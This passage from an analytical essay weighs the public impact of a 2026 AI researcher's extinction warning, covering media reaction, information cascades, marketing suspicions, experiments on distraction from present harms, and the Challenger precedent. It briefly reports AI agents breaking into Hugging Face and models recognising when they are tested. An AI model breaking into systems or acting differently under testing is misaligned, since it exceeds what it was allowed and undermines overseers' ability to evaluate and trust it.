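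Journalists objected mostly to what he left out. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, noted that he gave no screenshots, emails or examples of leaders ignoring a warning, and named no project that someone could shut down. She quotes the technology journalist Taylor Lorenz, who accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear". Forlini's claim that he proposed no legislation is a little unfair, since his posts mentioned a temporary ban on making models more capable. But he mainly appealed to other AI researchers, so he gave most of the people he frightened nothing to do, and fear appeals tend to work less well when they don't offer people an effective way to respond.

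### Wording, incidents and insiders

Within two days, Coxon's post had more than 150 million views. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares it with two earlier resignation posts. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million in 48 hours.

Lichtenberg calls Leike's post "nearly identical" to Coxon's, but Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". That is a complaint about management and doesn't mention anyone dying. Wording could explain some of the difference between Leike and Coxon, but it explains much less of the difference between Coxon and Sharma, who had warned that "the world is in peril".

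More than the wording changed between February and September. Lichtenberg reports that most Americans turned against new data centres in February and March, and many worried about their electricity bills. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Forlini thinks the break-in gave the public a tangible example of AI going wrong, and Coxon himself cited it.

On 7 September, the day before Coxon's warning, OpenAI's top scientist, Jakub Pachocki, cautioned that the world was unprepared for a rapid rise in AI and said he expected developers to slow down voluntarily, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Pachocki was far more senior than Coxon, yet lawmakers were responding to Coxon when they called for new rules that week. The summer's incidents can't explain the difference, because they were just as recent when Pachocki spoke. Coxon's blunter wording might explain it, but so might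 his resignation, Hubinger's reply or luck.

Politicians reacted quickly. Democratic Senator Chris Murphy spoke of a "blind race to build a death machine first", and Republican Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". Rozen reported for Reuters that the reaction was broader than the response to earlier staff warnings and included lawmakers who seldom argue forcefully about AI.

But much of what they called for was already under way. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) dates Sanders's proposal to 3 September, five days before the resignation. Cruz pointed to a bill he was writing with Senate Majority Leader John Thune, who had told Reuters in July that he had been working on it "for quite a while". Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to OpenAI that week to ask about its agents' behaviour, not about Coxon's prediction. Coxon probably made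 more politicians speak, and speak sooner, but there is little sign that he changed what they were proposing.

### Beliefs that another story can overturn

If a story persuades someone without giving her reasons, she can't defend her new belief, and the next good story may change her mind again. Lichtenberg describes a related problem, the information cascade, in which people copy a view because many others seem to hold it.

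Many people can agree on a claim with little evidence behind it. Suppose people start with no idea whether a claim is true, each gets a private hint that is right 70% of the time, and they announce their opinions in turn. If the first two say the claim is true, the third should agree even if her own hint points the other way, because two hints outweigh one. So should everyone after her. A million people may end up agreeing because of two hints, and a couple of good pieces of contrary evidence could change all their minds.

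Lichtenberg adds that a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. The size of Coxon's audience therefore doesn't indicate whether he was right.

One poll suggests that many people held the belief lightly even before September. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain reports on 3,008 registered voters interviewed in late May and early June 2026. About 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but most of them, 25% of the sample, did not rank AI among their two most important issues. Only about 2% both expected extinction and ranked AI that highly. The 25% may have felt they could do nothing about it, or may not have meant their answer very seriously.

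The poll doesn't show where voters got the belief, and an argument that people half remember could leave them in the same position. No experiment has tested whether people persuaded of AI risk by a story can be talked out of it by a rival story. This drawback is plausible, but nobody has shown that it is greater for stories than for arguments.

### Fear and bad laws

Lorenz predicted that Coxon's generalities would lead to "terrible policy". People who share her worry often point to nuclear power. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, Italians voted against nuclear power in referendums, and Italy had closed its last reactors by 1990. Critics of such decisions argue that countries without reactors burned more coal and gas, and that the resulting air pollution killed far more people than reactors would have.

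The comparison is weaker than it first looks, because Chernobyl was a real accident and people were reacting to more than a frightening story. Fear was also not the only cause of the nuclear industry's decline. American utilities had largely stopped ordering reactors in the 1970s, partly because of their cost, while France went on opening new ones into the 1990s. Kayser-Bril (2026) points out in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that the nuclear industry always played down its risks. If anything, Chernobyl is a warning about how an industry's reassurances can damage public trust when an accident happens.

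The claim that vivid warnings have distorted AI policy is so far only an assertion. Critics could most easily make it about halts to data centres, since a local moratorium slows useful AI along with the dangerous kind, and a company can still train its models elsewhere. Big Technology expects the researchers' warnings to encourage such pauses, but local opponents had already blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth roughly $130 billion, in the first quarter of 2026, months before Coxon resigned. At the national level, IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, said the chance of Congress passing AI safety legislation before the November election may be remote.

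Whether fear goes beyond the evidence also depends on how much evidence a government should need before it acts. The philosopher Huw Price (2024) argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it, a rule he sums up in his title, *Big bang, low bar*. By that standard, fear of a 10% chance of extinction doesn't go beyond the evidence merely because the evidence is uncertain. The rule is a reason to take the danger seriously, but it doesn't justify every measure that frightened people demand. A data-centre moratorium, for example, would still have to reduce the danger.

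### Tired and incredulous audiences

People who have lived through several predicted apocalypses have some reason to doubt the next one. In The American Conservative's *Will AI Kill Us All?*, a columnist remembers hiding under a school desk in nuclear drills while teachers explained that Soviet missiles could hit the principal's car. Warnings about nuclear winter and then climate change followed, and the columnist is "a little skeptical" of AI researchers as a result.

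But the same columnist goes on to say that too many knowledgeable people are worried for anyone to dismiss them, and asks them to be more specific. The response to Coxon's resignation also counts against fatigue. Lichtenberg describes it as at least the fifth notable safety-motivated departure or mass statement from leading AI companies since 2023, and it drew by far the most attention. This doesn't rule out fatigue, since people may have tired of such warnings and then taken notice again because of the break-ins, but the evidence for fatigue is anecdotal.

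Fatigue may become a larger problem when the dates pass. Suppose a reader thinks Hubinger's 10% estimate and zero risk are equally likely to be right. If humanity is still here in 2036, her confidence in his estimate should fall only from 50% to about 47%, because his estimate made survival likely. If he had said 95%, it should fall to about 5%. Someone who remembers only the headline will probably judge him as if he had said 95%, so leaving out the probability to make a warning more striking also makes its author look more foolish later.

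Vivid stories put some audiences off before they can grow tired of them, because the stories sound like film plots. The specialists interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* disliked the stories people usually tell about AI, and most of them traced those stories to science fiction rather than to the technology. Participants in Ashkinaze's satellite experiment similarly complained about implausible stories.

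It is less clear that plainer language would help. Big Technology applied the words "science fiction" to the researchers' percentages, which contain no vivid imagery. Coxon answered that the facts had changed. According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, he told Axios that models which recognise when someone is testing them once seemed like science fiction and were now a routine part of his work. Researchers have not yet tested whether vivid warnings meet more of this kind of disbelief than sober ones.

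### The suspicion of marketing

A company that says its product could end the world is also saying that the product is extraordinarily powerful. Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation that could reach $2 trillion. Axios reports that many people took Hubinger's post for either a disastrous gaffe or calculated "fear marketing". Coxon had expected to be suspected of marketing and wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt".

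He had better evidence than most people who say such things. Anthropic's employees had to stay six months before they owned any of their shares, and he left after four. His career may still benefit. Big Technology notes that critics of AI companies can hope for podcast appearances, book deals and jobs at lobby groups, but adds that this doesn't invalidate what they say.

The main reply to the marketing charge is that the warnings hurt the companies. Big Technology concluded that if they were a marketing attempt, they were "a massive failure." Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described the labs as "in full panic" about losing control of the politics. Politicians were calling for hearings and pauses just as the companies needed fast growth to justify their valuations. According to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*, David Sacks, chair of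 the president's council of science advisers, wrote that Anthropic's share sale must wait until someone had investigated Coxon's claims.

This is a good answer to the idea that Hubinger was trying to sell Claude or Anthropic's shares, but it doesn't address a different accusation from Kayser-Bril, who writes for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch. He thinks AI executives talked about extinction in 2023 to protect themselves from regulation, because politicians who worry about the distant future will leave present products alone. He notes that Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models that March, but none of them stopped. That suggests either hypocrisy or a race that none of them would leave first. In a Common Dreams report on why developers carry on, Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, cited the race and commercial incentives. Whatever the strategy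 achieved in 2023, by September 2026 the companies faced proposals for bans because of talk of extinction.

In his 7 October essay in Prospect, Philip Ball argues that Silicon Valley has cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, so successfully that it now seems to believe the myth itself. People who believe what they say aren't running a marketing campaign, though they may still be wrong. Ball is right that reporters paid too little attention to where the researchers' estimates came from. But the origin of a warning doesn't determine whether it is true. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely, told the BBC that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable".

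Some people do hold this suspicion, justified or not, but nobody has measured how many share it or how much it weakens a warning. It also depends more on the speaker than on the form of the message, since Hubinger met it after giving a probability and a plain statement of belief. Someone with nothing to sell might tell a vivid story without arousing it.

### Distraction from present harms

The best-tested criticism of vivid framing is that it distracts people from other dangers. Agar and Vilaça (2025), in *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, explain how this might happen. Charismatic species such as the Siberian tiger attract more money and sympathy than an endangered blind mole-rat, and Agar and Vilaça think threats can be charismatic too. Skynet, the murderous AI of the *Terminator* films, has a lot of charisma, while climate change has little.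 They combine this with the psychologist Elke Weber's idea that people have a "finite pool of worry", so worrying about one danger leaves less worry for others.

Agar and Vilaça also usefully distinguish worrying more because of new evidence from worrying more for any other reason, such as a film with attractive actors. By this test, the Hugging Face break-in was a proper reason to worry more, but the popularity of Coxon's post was not. They present their claim that Skynet draws worry away from climate change as a conjecture, and they did not measure worry about either.

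Other critics say that governments have already been distracted. Kayser-Bril recalls that official American and European documents used to list proven risks such as discrimination. In September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated a warning about extinction in a speech, and a few months later, he says, she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act. He offers no evidence that the first event led to the second.

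Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. They argue that such speculation harms efforts to regulate current AI. Their review is good evidence about the quality of those papers, but not about what legislators would have done without them. One of their examples, the Californian bill SB 1047, also counts against their argument. They criticise its alarmist framing, but it would have required safety testing and made large AI companies legally liable for harm. If talk of extinction is meant to protect companies from regulation, it didn't stop legislators from passing this bill, although the governor vetoed it.

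Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about catastrophic risks distracts the public from present harms. They ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them in the United States and the rest in the United Kingdom. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about catastrophic risks, about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

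The catastrophic headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They also raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause present harms, by 0.18 and 0.12, though the second increase was not statistically reliable. If worry were a fixed quantity, concern about present harms should have fallen. In every group of the third experiment, people considered present harms more likely than existential ones.

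One result favours the critics. In the second experiment, people who read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so they corrected for the chance that some would look true by accident, and the result then narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051). In the third and largest experiment, people who read about catastrophe rated the impact 0.11 points higher. The range of effects compatible with that result, calculated from the reported p-value of 0.45, runs from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a fall as large as the earlier one looks unlikely.

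This is fairly strong evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people care less about bias or lost jobs. It doesn't fully test the finite pool, because a person can rate every danger as high, whereas a parliament has limited time for debate. Hoes and Gilardi also didn't study politicians or the effects of reading such headlines for months. Distraction is the alleged harm with the most evidence against it for ordinary readers, but the claim that it affects governments remains an assertion.

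The events of September fit their result. Axios reports that Americans had been souring on AI over jobs, power bills and data centres long before extinction became a mainstream topic. Extinction then became one more reason to dislike AI. Price asks why people shouldn't care about both risks, since the same regulators will have to deal with both and decisions made now may limit later choices.

### What silence would have cost

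Price's main example is a warning that failed. In January 1986, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the booster rockets for the space shuttle *Challenger*, expected temperatures below freezing at launch and knew that cold could make the rockets' rubber seals fail. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, had predicted "a catastrophe of the highest order" in a memo six months earlier. The day before the launch, he and his colleagues spent hours using their data to argue for a delay. Their managers at first recommended one, but gave way after NASA officials objected and one asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. *Challenger* launched the next day, and all seven crew members died.

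The engineers had relevant expertise, good evidence and the attention of the people in charge, which are the conditions an advocate of analytical argument would want. A more vivid warning of an explosion might not have saved the crew either, because Boisjoly's memo had already mentioned "loss of human life". The managers were under pressure to launch, and nobody outside the discussion knew about the danger in time to object.

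The public is in a similar position with AI. According to Axios, companies work with unreleased models weeks before anyone else sees them and have early data on future ones months in advance. Their staff are therefore often warning about progress that outsiders can't observe. In July, more than 1,100 of them signed a sober petition asking the US government to help slow AI development down. Some policymakers took it up, but it drew far less reaction than Coxon did. If he and Hubinger had kept quiet, or had written as carefully as Pachocki, they would have misled fewer people about the odds, but far fewer would have learned that the head of alignment research at a leading AI company thinks the company has no plan for controlling what it is trying to build.
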